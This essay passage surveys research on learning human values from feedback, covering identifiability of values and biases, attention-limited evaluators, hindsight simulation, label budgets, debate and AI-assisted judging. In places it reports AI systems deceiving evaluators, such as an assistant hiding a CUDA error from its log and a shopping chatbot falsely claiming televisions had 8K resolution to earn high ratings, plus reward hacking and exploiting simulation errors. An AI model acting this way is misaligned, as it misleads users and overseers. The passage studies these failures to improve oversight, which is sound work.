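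The conjecture could be wrong. If people behave as they do because they have certain values and biases, then describing those values and biases might be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. The fixed-rule explanation would then have to contain the true pair, and would always be slightly longer. A similar substitution seems possible in physics, where a list of everything that happens could replace the laws of nature, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless there. But while a physicist can use either of two theories that make identical predictions in every possible case, an engineer still has to choose between two explanations that agree about everything a person would do, because a robot built to serve the values in one might work against the values in the other.

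Even a difference of a few bits could matter in principle. The standard formal version of this preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would make the reversed pair about a thousand times less likely than the true one. But differences this small depend on the programming language. If the language has a shorter instruction for picking the worst option than for picking the best, the reversed pair might need fewer bits than the true one.

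Accounting for a program's running time doesn't solve the problem either, because following a fixed rule takes no longer than producing the behaviour in any other way. In an introduction to Armstrong's post, the researcher Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the techniques machine learning uses to keep models simple. He still takes it as a sign that those techniques would not be enough either.

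### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People often agree about what someone values and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observing behaviour, which they call *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. The need for such assumptions is an instance of David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot, on its own, establish how they ought to be.

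A system could assume, for instance, that people who express regret usually wanted something else. This would help it interpret someone who sighs at a badly cleaned table, but would mislead it about someone who politely thanks a relative for an unwanted present. A full list of such exceptions could be as complicated as the biases themselves.

Examining the person's brain might help, but the findings would also need interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house, who can lose only if her opponent, Bob, holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. When she calls his bet, she may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and trust his confidence, so two opposite goals can lead to the same move. If she were a computer program with accurately named variables, her code would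 show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

Every method of reward learning makes some normative assumption, if only that β is positive, so a method should be judged by whether its assumption is good enough for the task. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of decisions, and note that both fields generally assume people maximise expected reward. They describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Few drivers want to waste time in traffic, so it is reasonable to treat their choices as roughly rational. The same assumption is harder to justify for someone judging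 a long proof.

### Learning the biases from data

A less demanding approach is to assume only part of the planner and learn the rest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner. But a system that allows only for random errors gives no basis for choosing this explanation over the alternative that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

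Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption alone is not enough to separate values from errors, because someone who always seeks the worst outcome also plans consistently. They therefore tried adding one of two further assumptions.

- *The system knows the person's rewards in some tasks.* A neural network learns from 7,000 such tasks how the person turns rewards into behaviour. The system then keeps the network fixed and, in 1,000 other tasks, searches for the rewards that would make the network reproduce what the person did.
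- *The person is close to rational.* The network first learns to imitate a simulated perfect planner. The system then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

They tested both on 12 simulated people moving around grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Six made no random errors: an unbiased planner, one who gave in to nearby temptations, one who took long detours to avoid them, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. The other six had the same tendencies but also made random errors. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would get by pursuing the inferred rewards.

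| Method | Average for all 12 people | Unbiased person, no random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, assumes perfect rationality | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Neural network, assumes the Boltzmann model | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Neural network, learns biases from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Neural network, learns biases starting near rationality | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Neural network, learns biases with no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% |
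| Exact planner, assumes no biases | 71.9% | 98.1% |

On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming either standard model. For the unbiased person, the version without a starting point, which lacked the normative assumption, correctly predicted 72% of actions on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started near rationality. But the values it inferred were almost worthless, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

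The neural network used as the planner plans only approximately, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the resulting loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results are more mixed. The exact planner did better than both learning methods for all six people who made no random errors, even though it ignored their biases. But random errors often made it perform much worse, which is why its average was only 71.9%.

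The experiment involved no real people, and its assumptions would be hard to meet with them. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, Shah called the version with known rewards unrealistic in practice but useful for building intuition.

Later methods often estimate how rational people are in a given situation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that this gives less weight to every response to a question that tends to trigger a bias, including responses from people who avoided the bias.

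### Close differences and hidden ones

Evaluators may also judge one question well and another badly because the second takes more effort. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examines what can be learned from choices when attention is limited. It starts from *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which people weigh the value of information against the effort of getting it.

Suppose an evaluator compares options 1 and 0. Let ω stand for the relevant evidence, such as whether one of two programs has a security flaw. The evaluator doesn't know ω in advance, and decides how closely their choice will depend on it. They maximise

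expected payoff − κ × (information about ω contained in the choice)

where κ is the price of information. Write P(a|ω) for the probability of choosing option a when the evidence is ω, P̄(a) for the average of that probability over all the evidence they might face, and u(a, ω) for the payoff. If the evaluator has divided their attention as well as possible, the quantity

u(a, ω) − κ ln(P(a|ω) / P̄(a))

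is the same for both options, because otherwise they would gain by choosing one of them slightly more often. Setting the two values equal and rearranging gives

ln(P(1|ω) / P(0|ω)) = ln(P̄(1) / P̄(0)) + (1/κ)(u(1, ω) − u(0, ω))

The left side is the log-odds of choosing option 1. Ortega and Braun's formula for the cost of thinking has a similar form, but here the default follows from what the evaluator expects, and the price κ can differ from question to question. Xing therefore models choices as

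log-odds = default tendency + attention × reward gap

Attention replaces β and is never negative. The reward gap is the difference the evaluator would find after considering everything relevant. The default tendency also includes the effects of order, format and eye-catching details.

Xing presents the theory as motivation for this model, not proof of it. The derived equation holds for one state of the evidence, whereas the percentages in a dataset average over many. The equation also doesn't apply if the evaluator knows the gap in advance, since they would have no information to gather and would always choose the better option.

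In the model, a choice can be hard because, in Xing's terms, the options are close or the difference between them is hidden. Suppose two programs are almost equally good, with a gap of 0.2, and evaluators' attention is 1. The log-odds of choosing the better program are 0.2, so 55% of evaluators choose it. Now suppose one of two other programs has a serious security flaw, making the gap 4, but the flaw is so hard to find that attention is only 0.05. The log-odds are again 0.2, and 55% again choose the better program. Standard RLHF would infer a gap of 0.2 in both cases.

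### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can change the order of the inferred rewards, while equally low attention to every question would only rescale them. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and evaluators have no default tendencies. For a small number ε, the log-odds are ε for choosing A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C. The table uses ε = 0.1.

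| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.07 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.33 |

This could happen if A is a long technical answer that takes effort to check, while B and C are short and the mistake in C is obvious next to B.

The majority is right about every pair. But if evaluators see each pair equally often, standard RLHF ranks B above A. For small log-odds, fitting the rewards is almost the same as minimising the squared errors

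(r_A − r_B − ε)² + (r_A − r_C − ε)² + (r_B − r_C − 5ε)²

With r_C set to 0, the minimum satisfies 2r_A − r_B = 2ε and 2r_B − r_A = 4ε, so r_A ≈ 2.67ε and r_B ≈ 3.33ε. B's easy win over C raises it above A, which had only narrow wins. Xing reports that the order is the same at ε = 0.4, where the majorities are 60%, 60% and 88%.

More votes in the same proportions would only increase the system's confidence that B is best. But the ranking depends partly on which comparisons the developers collect. If evaluators compared A with B three times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted rewards would be about 3.14ε for A and 2.86ε for B, putting A above B.

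The test that Hamilton and colleagues trace to Good can detect this kind of problem. In logarithmic form, it requires the log-odds around any loop to add up to zero. Here the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. Xing shows that a set of rewards fits the choices exactly if and only if every loop passes this test.

Passing the test does not show that the rewards are right. Suppose evaluators pay equal attention to every pair but like concise answers, so each answer gets a brevity bonus that stays the same in every comparison. Every loop then adds up to zero, and the fitted rewards reproduce the choices perfectly. But the rewards include the bonus, so a concise, wrong answer may rank above a long, correct one.

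Choices do not separate rewards, attention and defaults, so a more flexible model cannot remove the ambiguity. Suppose 73% of evaluators choose A over B, giving log-odds of 1. If they pay full attention, A could be better by 1 with no default tendency, or B could be better by 2 with a default tendency of 3 towards A. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of default tendencies reproduces the choices exactly.

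If we assume that there are no default tendencies, the majority always favours the better option unless attention is zero. We could then infer from the choices that A is better than B and B better than C, but not by how much. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it means counting a consistent liking for A as a sign of A's quality and not of a weakness for its format.

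### The cost of low attention

Low attention also makes votes much less informative, even when the system knows how low it is. Suppose the gap between two answers is δ, evaluators have no default tendency, and a system wants to find out which answer is better. Xing proves that to keep the chance of error at or below α, it needs at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (attention² × δ²)

votes. With a gap of 1 and an error rate of 5%, this minimum is about 3 votes if attention is 1, about 320 if attention is 0.1, and about 32,000 if attention is 0.01. Ten times less attention therefore requires a hundred times as many votes. With no attention at all, no number is enough.

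This is a problem for systems that choose their own questions. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model, a vote is most informative about the size of the gap between two options when evaluators are split evenly, so it makes sense to ask more questions that split them. But evaluators also split evenly when they have missed the relevant difference, and then more votes from them would reveal nothing. Xing argues that it can be much better to collect fewer votes, with more attention given to each.

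### Cycles in Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes comparing 64 language models. Xing left out ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and kept only models linked by comparisons, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. About 4.2% of the squared variation in log-odds was *cyclic*, meaning that no set of scores for the models could represent it.

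Chance alone produces some cyclic variation, because the percentages come from limited numbers of votes. In 2,000 simulations in which every model had a single true score, it averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of simulations. Chance alone was therefore unlikely to produce the observed figure (p = 0.008). The result held when Xing required at least 200 votes per pair (p = 0.008), and barely held with a minimum of 50 (p = 0.046). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened it to p = 0.06.

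The mismatch is statistically clear but small. After correcting for chance, Xing found that using a single score per model lost about 0.0013 bits of information per vote (the result of a fair coin toss contains one bit). This may hardly matter for an overall ranking of chatbots, but a small average loss could easily hide a larger one on rare questions with hidden dangers.

The cycles may also come from pooling votes on Chatbot Arena from many people asking about many different things, which can produce cycles even if everyone pays full attention. Suppose half the voters think A is better than B and C by 2 and rate B and C equally. The other half think A and B are better than C by 2 and rate A and B equally. If everyone follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, 69% of all voters choose A over B and 69% choose B over C. A single set of scores that fits those two figures would predict that 83%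 choose A over C, but 88% do.

Xing acknowledges this explanation and notes that the platform decided which models to compare. The cyclic share was largest for coding questions, at 8.1% against 4.5% expected by chance, which fits the idea that code takes more attention to judge. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088), and mathematical questions, which can also be hard to judge, showed no excess. The data are good evidence against a single score per model, but they only weakly support attention as the reason.

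### Response times and gaze

Since choices alone cannot separate a small gap from low attention, one could also record how long people take to choose. In a common psychological model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough, which takes less time when the gap is large. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that response times take almost no effort to collect, and that earlier work used them to learn preferences from much less data. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that response times often correlate with the gaps that models infer from choices alone, but describes the relationship as complex.

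Xing tested the idea on data from an earlier experiment in which the true gap was known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Some participants' choices depended on the gap six times as strongly as others' did, so assuming one β for everyone would have been badly wrong.

A single choice contained 0.33 bits of information about the gap, including which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about its size. Response time contained 0.035 bits about the size, which is modest but about 350 times as much as the choice contained. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

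People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. For a given gap, each extra second spent looking at one bar instead of the other was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one more level of quality. Looking longer at a bar may bias people towards it, or they may look longer at the bar they are already inclined to choose. If looking longer does bias people, eye tracking could help to estimate the default tendency.

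People judging angles can see everything relevant, but people judging programs may not. Response times can indicate how difficult a choice felt, which may differ from how difficult it was. An evaluator who misses a security flaw in one of two otherwise equal programs will probably take as long as if the programs were equally good, so their response time will suggest a small gap. Someone comparing two cleaning attempts who sees a spotless tabletop but not the crumbs on the floor may choose the wrong attempt quickly and confidently.

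### Testing people by changing what happens

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether a system can identify a biased user by intervening. In their setup, users repeatedly try options that either succeed or fail, and the system observes only which options they choose.

Some biases are impossible to detect just by watching a user's choices. Suppose two options succeed 50% and 20% of the time, but a user mistakes half of all failures for successes. To this user, the options seem to succeed 75% and 60% of the time. The user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options really do succeed that often, however long the system watches.

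*Confirmation bias* is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In this model, the more a user trusts an option, the more likely they are to overlook its failures. Biechy and colleagues prove that a system can detect this by making a trusted option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a biased one will probably keep choosing it. The test works only if the user was already very confident in the option, and it assumes that biased and unbiased users otherwise learn the same way. It also cannot detect some other biases. For example, a user who overlooks a fixed share of successes but notices every failure will react to the forced failures exactly as an unbiased user would.

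Deliberately making a product fail is a drastic way to learn about its users, and it still requires a model of how they learn. Some assumptions are much easier to accept than others. Engineers can use comparisons with known answers to check whether slow choices indicate small differences in value between the options. Nobody can prove from behaviour that people are not pursuing the opposite of what they want, but hardly anyone would object to assuming they are not. Standard RLHF makes convenient assumptions that deserve more suspicion: that evaluators pay equal attention to every question, and that they do not favour answers merely for being long, fluent or confident. Xing cites research showing that reward models pick up features such as length, so a system trained on them may learn to write longer answers when its evaluators wanted more accurate ones.

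## The view that people should be given better conditions for choosing

If evaluators approve long answers because they have no time to check them, engineers can try to estimate how much of the approval is a mistake, or they can give the evaluators more time, which doesn't require a theory of how people go wrong. Better conditions could in principle help evaluators who cannot see everything that happened, cannot judge what they see, or cannot put their values into numbers. But they usually make each choice more expensive, and some kinds of help make people's choices worse.

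### Judging after the consequences

In the CUDA example, an evaluator reads a log from which the assistant has removed an error message. If the evaluator tried to run a calculation on the graphics card before giving feedback, they would discover that CUDA was missing, and the assistant would gain nothing by hiding the error. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting feedback this way, after evaluators have seen the results of a system's advice. Exposing people to real consequences can be slow or harmful, so the method uses a second model to simulate those consequences.

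Suppose a customer rates a shopping chatbot as soon as the conversation ends. They have to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that prediction more favorable by exaggerating. In hindsight simulation, a simulated customer decides what to buy. A model that predicts what happens next, called a *world model*, then generates the outcome without using the chatbot's claims, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing that outcome. Exaggeration may still persuade the customer to buy, but it does not change how well the product meets their needs.

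Evaluators do not have to see every consequence. Suppose a reward t steps later counts for γ^t of its value, rewards vary by at most R, and the evaluator sees N steps. Liang and colleagues show that the unseen remainder can change the difference between two returns by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. When γ is close to 1, late consequences matter almost as much as early ones, and the limit is much less reassuring because it shrinks very slowly with each step.

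Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see the features of the three products on offer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. The score for buying a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scored 0.8.

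After training on immediate feedback, one small model received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true value to customers averaged −0.71. In one conversation it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Training with simulated hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the true value to 0.18.

The researchers then had 200 people each try one of two finished chatbots. Buyers rated the service, found out whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to return the product.

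| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that a large difference in quality may not show up in immediate ratings. It is weaker evidence about collecting hindsight feedback from people, because a language model supplied all the feedback used in training.

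An inaccurate simulation did surprisingly little harm. The true value fell from 0.18 to 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself instead of a model ten times its size. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do not depend on what the chatbot says, so training gives the chatbot no incentive to distort them. But the chatbot could still learn to exploit an existing error. If the world model wrongly predicted that every cheap television had 8K resolution, the chatbot would learn to steer customers towards cheap televisions.

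A single outcome can also mislead evaluators because it may be the result of luck. Someone who sees a traveller come home safely may approve of the advice to skip travel insurance. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people often consider what else could have happened, and may prefer a decision with a worse result if the alternative could easily have gone wrong. To judge that risk, evaluators would need to see a range of simulated outcomes.

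Hindsight helps most when evaluators cannot see what happened or what will happen next. It helps less when they would not recognise a bad outcome, such as a program with a security flaw that nobody has exploited yet. Liang and colleagues also concede that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Most medical advice would involve such chains.

### Teaching people to choose as the system assumes

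*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests ways to change how people choose so that their choices fit the learning system's formula. In a delivery game much like the one in Knox and colleagues' study, the researchers tried to get people to compare clips by either partial return (the reward within the clip) or regret (the shortfall from the best decisions). The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, and the others had 9 or 10.

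| What the researchers changed | Aiming for partial return | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score of each clip | Choices fitted better; system learned better | Choices fitted better; system learned better |
| Taught people to calculate the score | Choices fitted better; system learned worse | Choices fitted better; system learned better |
| Taught the score in one game and tested people in another | Choices fitted better; system learned better | No clear change in fit; system learned better |
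| Reworded the question | Choices fitted slightly better; system learned better | No significant change in fit; system learned better |

Displaying the scores is only a proof of concept, because engineers who could calculate them would already know the reward function. The other changes are practical. The easiest was rewording the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or about good decision-making.

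Making people's choices fit the formula more closely did not always help. People who learned to calculate partial return followed the formula more closely, but the system learned worse behaviour from their choices. The researchers attribute this to the fact that partial return leaves the reward ambiguous. People normally look ahead when they compare clips, and training them to stop removes information the system could have used.

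The effects were also hard to predict. People who learned to calculate regret in one game and then had to learn a second game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping they would consider where the van ended up. Instead, the question significantly shifted their choices towards regret.

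When people cannot put their values into numbers, these methods make their choices a more faithful substitute. They do not reveal hidden crumbs or make a proof easier to follow.

Training people might change what they express as well as how they express it. The researchers say they influence only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. Their experiments could not test this, because the researchers told participants what everything in the game was worth. When payoffs are not stated and people partly construct their preferences while answering, a question about "better decision-making" might change those preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* found that a short video shifted people's choices. Earlier studies found that people who know their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgment to teach it a norm they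 approve of.

Asking several questions and keeping the answers separate can reduce the risk. The researchers suggest asking people to make some choices by partial return and others by regret. The first kind would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and the second would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### A few good labels and many cheap ones

Few projects can afford good conditions for every judgment. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies how to divide a fixed budget between accurate labels and cheap, unreliable ones. Mallen and Belrose trained Llama-3-8B, a small language model, to classify answers to questions as right or wrong, first on the cheap labels and then on the accurate ones. They assumed that an accurate label cost $1 and a cheap one $0.10.

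| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

On a small budget, the model learned more from many cheap labels than from the few accurate ones the same money would buy. On a large budget, cheap labels were a waste of money. On budgets in between, cheap labels improved the model until adding more helped little, and accurate labels then improved it further. With $257, buying nine cheap labels for every accurate one meant spending roughly the same amount on each kind.

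Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a broad knowledge test after training on about ten such labels. Mallen and Belrose think this kind of training mostly gets a model to output what it has already learned. If so, supervising a more capable system could sometimes take less human effort, at least when it has already learned the answers.

But the cheap labels came from a smaller language model, not from hurried people, and every question had a known answer. Mallen and Belrose say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble ones that challenge human experts. They also tried using the accurate labels for the questions that the half-trained model was least sure about, which raised accuracy from 77% to 79% on a budget of $257. Choosing questions this way would probably not uncover the crumbs on the floor. If spotless tabletops are always labeled good in the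 cheap data, the model will confidently predict that they are good, so engineers would also need to inspect some attempts at random.

Xing's attention model gives a rough idea of when a careful judgment is worth its cost. For example, a judgment that costs ten times as much as a less careful one is worth buying if the evaluator is more than about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as attentive.

*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) considers a similar budget problem for human judgments of AI outputs, in which researchers can pay for a preference alone or pay more to learn the true answer as well. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) combines a few full labels with many from narrow specialists who can only say that a particular option is wrong. For example, a heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but able to rule out heart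 disease. Suppose each question has four options, and the specialists are equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong ones. If they rule out the system's answer 10% of the time, the system must be wrong about 30% of the time, an estimate that doesn't require anyone to identify a correct answer.

Accurate labels can overcome a lack of expertise and a restricted view, but only in the cases that are labelled. The system has to generalise from those cases to the rest.

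### Advice, opposing arguments and evidence

AI systems can also help people to judge, which would cost much less than hiring experts. But a persuasive system may convince people of its own mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after a conversation with an AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side. People corrected 75% of their wrong judgments when the adviser argued for the correct side, and abandoned 51% of their right ones when it argued for the wrong side. Overall accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

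In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers. Supporters of debate hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. When Rahman and colleagues used debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%.

The best recent trial was a harder test of debate. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology. About half started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person saw only one debate or consulted one adviser, so earlier sessions could not influence them. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and advisers.

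| How people reached their verdict | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after debates were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each). But 57.6% is not much better than chance, and the debate group started ten points below the group with one adviser, which gave it more room to improve. When the final question was about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance.

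Voting improved the results, but discussion did not. People who discussed a debate with one another were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Judgments that people rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgments reached that level. A reward-learning system could therefore collect independent votes after a debate and give more weight to those cast with high confidence.

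Weaker AI models were less reliable judges than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate may still be useful in training with AI judges. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate leads to less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback.

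In these trials the single adviser was wrong about half the time. Evaluators usually deal with systems that are mostly right, so they may stop checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions and an AI model that they knew was usually right. The model got 75% of the questions right when asked directly. People who had talked to it got 71% right, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

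Showing people arguments for both answers first did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. It made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, where oversight matters most, but their stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In a second study, people researched the system's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

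Showing people evidence without a verdict may be the safest way to help them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, varied what an AI assistant showed people who were fact-checking answers from Google's Gemini. They focused on 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about. When the assistant showed its evidence, reasoning and verdict, people were right 86% of the time if the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than people without help if it was wrong. When it showed only search results and quotations, accuracy rose from 71% to 79% where its hidden verdict was correct, and did not fall where the verdict was wrong. A one-round debate made no significant difference.

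Jain and colleagues got the best results by dividing the work between the assistant and people. The assistant alone was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the assistant decided the cases it was confident about and people who saw its evidence voted on the other 280.

Small AI errors may be the hardest to catch. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used AI help to identify which legal provision a piece of online content broke. Their accuracy fell most when the AI's answer was wrong but close to correct. Errors did less damage when people used "evaluative AI", which generally presents evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. When the AI was right, people given conventional explanations decided faster than those using evaluative AI and were about as accurate.

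These methods are meant mainly for people who can see the behaviour but cannot judge it. Evidence and debate can also reveal something that evaluators missed, but only if the assistant or one of the debaters knows about it. For example, a debater could point out the crumbs if it had access to the robot's floor camera, but not if it had seen only the tabletop. Neither method tells people how many streaks are as bad as one chipped cup.

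### Checks that need no evaluator

For some tasks, such as checking a mathematical proof, a program can do the judging. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The first version was 17 million lines long, far more than any evaluator could read, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

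With this kind of check, people do not need expertise to judge whether the steps are correct, and confident writing or invented evidence cannot affect the result. But the check shows only that the proof supports the statement as written in Lean. People still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended, and a mathematician who wanted to understand why the conjecture is true may be disappointed by a correct proof that does not explain it.

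Tests of ordinary software are much less complete, and the programs in Wen and colleagues' study got better at passing simple tests without becoming much more accurate. Most requests to a general assistant have no precise specification to check against. A sensor could count the crumbs on the floor, but someone would still have to decide whether collecting the last few was worth another ten minutes.

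### Keeping up with harder behaviour

Better conditions are a lasting solution only if they improve as fast as the behaviour becomes harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were better critics, but they also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. It also cites a study of oversight in four games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. Debate was the most successful method for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

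Some earlier successes may also fade. In a more optimistic study, people with an AI model beat both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that study and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

Help can also stop working because people improve. Between the first and last rounds of Jain and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of people working without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, showing people evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help at all (p = 0.004). A more capable assistant might have been useful again, but the designers would have had to notice that the old one was now making people less accurate.

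The prospects therefore depend heavily on the task. Mechanical checks can keep pace with stronger systems when people can state exactly what they want, and hindsight can when the consequences appear quickly and are easy to recognise. For open-ended work that evaluators do not understand, the best evidence so far is a trial in which debate and voting raised people's accuracy to 65%. Engineers could repeat such trials with each stronger system to find out when people's choices stop being reliable. But the trials need questions with known answers, so they will reveal least about the behaviour that is hardest to judge.
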